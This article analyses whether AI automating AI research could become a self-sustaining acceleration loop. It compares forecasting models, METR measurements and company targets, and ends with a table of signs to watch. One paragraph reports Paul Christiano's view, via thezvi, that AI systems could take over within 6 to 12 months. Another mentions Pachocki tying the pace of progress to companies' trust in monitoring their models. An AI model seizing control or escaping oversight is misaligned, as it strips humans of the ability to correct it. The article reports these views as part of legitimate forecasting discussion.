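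The strength of the loop can also change over time. If AI can improve only the processes that use half of a training run's compute, Amdahl's law limits the gain for the whole run to a factor of 2. Some algorithms also have a maximum efficiency, so code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the part that was holding it back.

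A METR experiment on the nanoGPT speedrun, with results from July 2026, found this kind of levelling off, which fits the apple-picking model. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. An agent found its first gains for less, but it made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The curve came from a single run.

The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI becoming much better at optimising algorithms, which can be tested quickly, but improving more slowly at work that is hard to check. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then speed up while the effect on the economy lagged behind.

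Companies could settle much of this by releasing data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets among staff, data, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, and for experiments that measure how much more a stronger model helps than its predecessor. METR's comparison of people using Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 was a small step in that direction.

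### Why other forecasts differ

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* because they include more feedback loops. In their model, discoveries in one research sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Two loops that would each fade alone can then sustain each other. For example, if a 1% improvement in software or hardware raises the rate of discoveries by 0.7% in the same sector and 0.4% in the other, neither sector reaches the threshold by itself. But if both improve by 1%, the rate of discoveries in each rises by 1.1%, and progress accelerates.

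In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues leaves out the economic loops, partly because they expect those loops to be slower. The simulation result deserves more weight if AI revenue will quickly turn into chips and research. But the simulation starts from full automation of software research, so it can't be used to forecast when that will happen.

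Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software progress alone could cause such an explosion, even with a fixed supply of chips. It compares growth in software with growth in research effort and concludes that software has probably grown faster. That conclusion depends on how one measures effort. Forethought counts human researchers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count experiment compute. If part of the past progress came from having more chips, a headcount overstates how much researchers contributed and how much automated researchers could do without more chips.

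The AI Futures Project treats coding and research judgement as separate abilities in its forecasting model. Faster coding helps a company run more experiments, up to the limit set by its chips, while better judgement makes each experiment more useful. Judgement therefore has a large effect on how fast progress can go once AI does all the coding, but nobody has a good measure of how quickly it is improving. One of Jaffe and Sherburn's two measures grows 16-fold when extrapolated for a year, and the other grows only 1.8-fold.

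The group moved its forecasts earlier after METR's assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the update, thezvi puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says the AI Futures Project is more confident. thezvi also reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

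Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It is hard to tell whether it will, because a year of data can't easily distinguish a single jump in pace from a continuing rise. METR's assessment saw no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

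Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion, estimating that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The values used by Cunningham and colleagues imply that it needs to be only 1.8 times stronger. In their terms, Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Different figures for researcher uplift could explain most of this gap. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview gives a strength of 0.18 in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, or 0.10 with the 0.55 exponent, which is almost exactly Naam's range. Strong diminishing returns, which Naam also expects, would have a similar effect.

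Later evidence has weakened one of Naam's supporting arguments. According to Noahpinion, he wrote in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress, but METR's assessment two months later found one. His argument about diminishing returns has held up better. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of it costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, companies would have to keep spending more to maintain the current pace, which they may not be able to do for long.

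### What the companies expect

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI would decide whether a system qualifies, as it did for its research intern. A qualifying system could still contribute less than the company's human researchers, so the target doesn't give a date for either milestone.

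In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. Under the policy in force since July, the threshold requires double the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate of 1.9 times is just short of a doubling, but the policy also counts a pace that Anthropic expects to reach.

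Both companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress, so they have an incentive to make these statements. Anthropic's is somewhat more credible than a blog post because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in a prospectus, but Anthropic commits to very little by saying "may imminently". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report with the company's analysis, according to ETV Bharat.

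Forecasters outside the companies were more cautious, at least in 2025. That August, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. According to thezvi, METR's researchers were surprised by how much Anthropic had accelerated by late 2026.

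Companies could also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on whether companies trust their ability to monitor their models, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If the March 2028 target slips for reasons like these, the delay won't be evidence that the feedback loop is weak.

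### Signs to watch for

Because the forecasts disagree so widely, observable signs may be more useful than dates. The thresholds in this table are judgement calls, and someone else could reasonably set them higher or lower.

| Sign | Threshold | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up algorithmic progress | More than 2×, lasting a year and several model releases | About 1.85×, with a range of 1.5× to 2.4×, from the arithmetic on METR's estimate |
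| Agents find deep improvements that companies use in frontier models | At least two a year, each cutting the compute for a full-size training run by a third | None known; AlphaEvolve's faster kernel saved 1% of Gemini's training time |
| People intervene less | Agents complete 90% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided, counting failures | People intervened in over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI |
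| Human research staff stop mattering for pace | Halving the staff slows progress by less than 5%, with compute fixed | No public test |

The first sign could appear while agents still depended on people for every important decision. The second and third are better evidence of what AI could do alone, and so of when its share might overtake people's. Either of these two could also appear without the other. Agents might finish nearly every task that researchers give them without finding something like Muon, or they might find one major improvement among a thousand failed attempts.

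A company could meet the fourth threshold and still need people. If most of its 1,000 researchers spend their time supervising agents, losing 500 of them might have little effect. But progress could still depend on 20 of those who stayed, because they choose what the agents work on.
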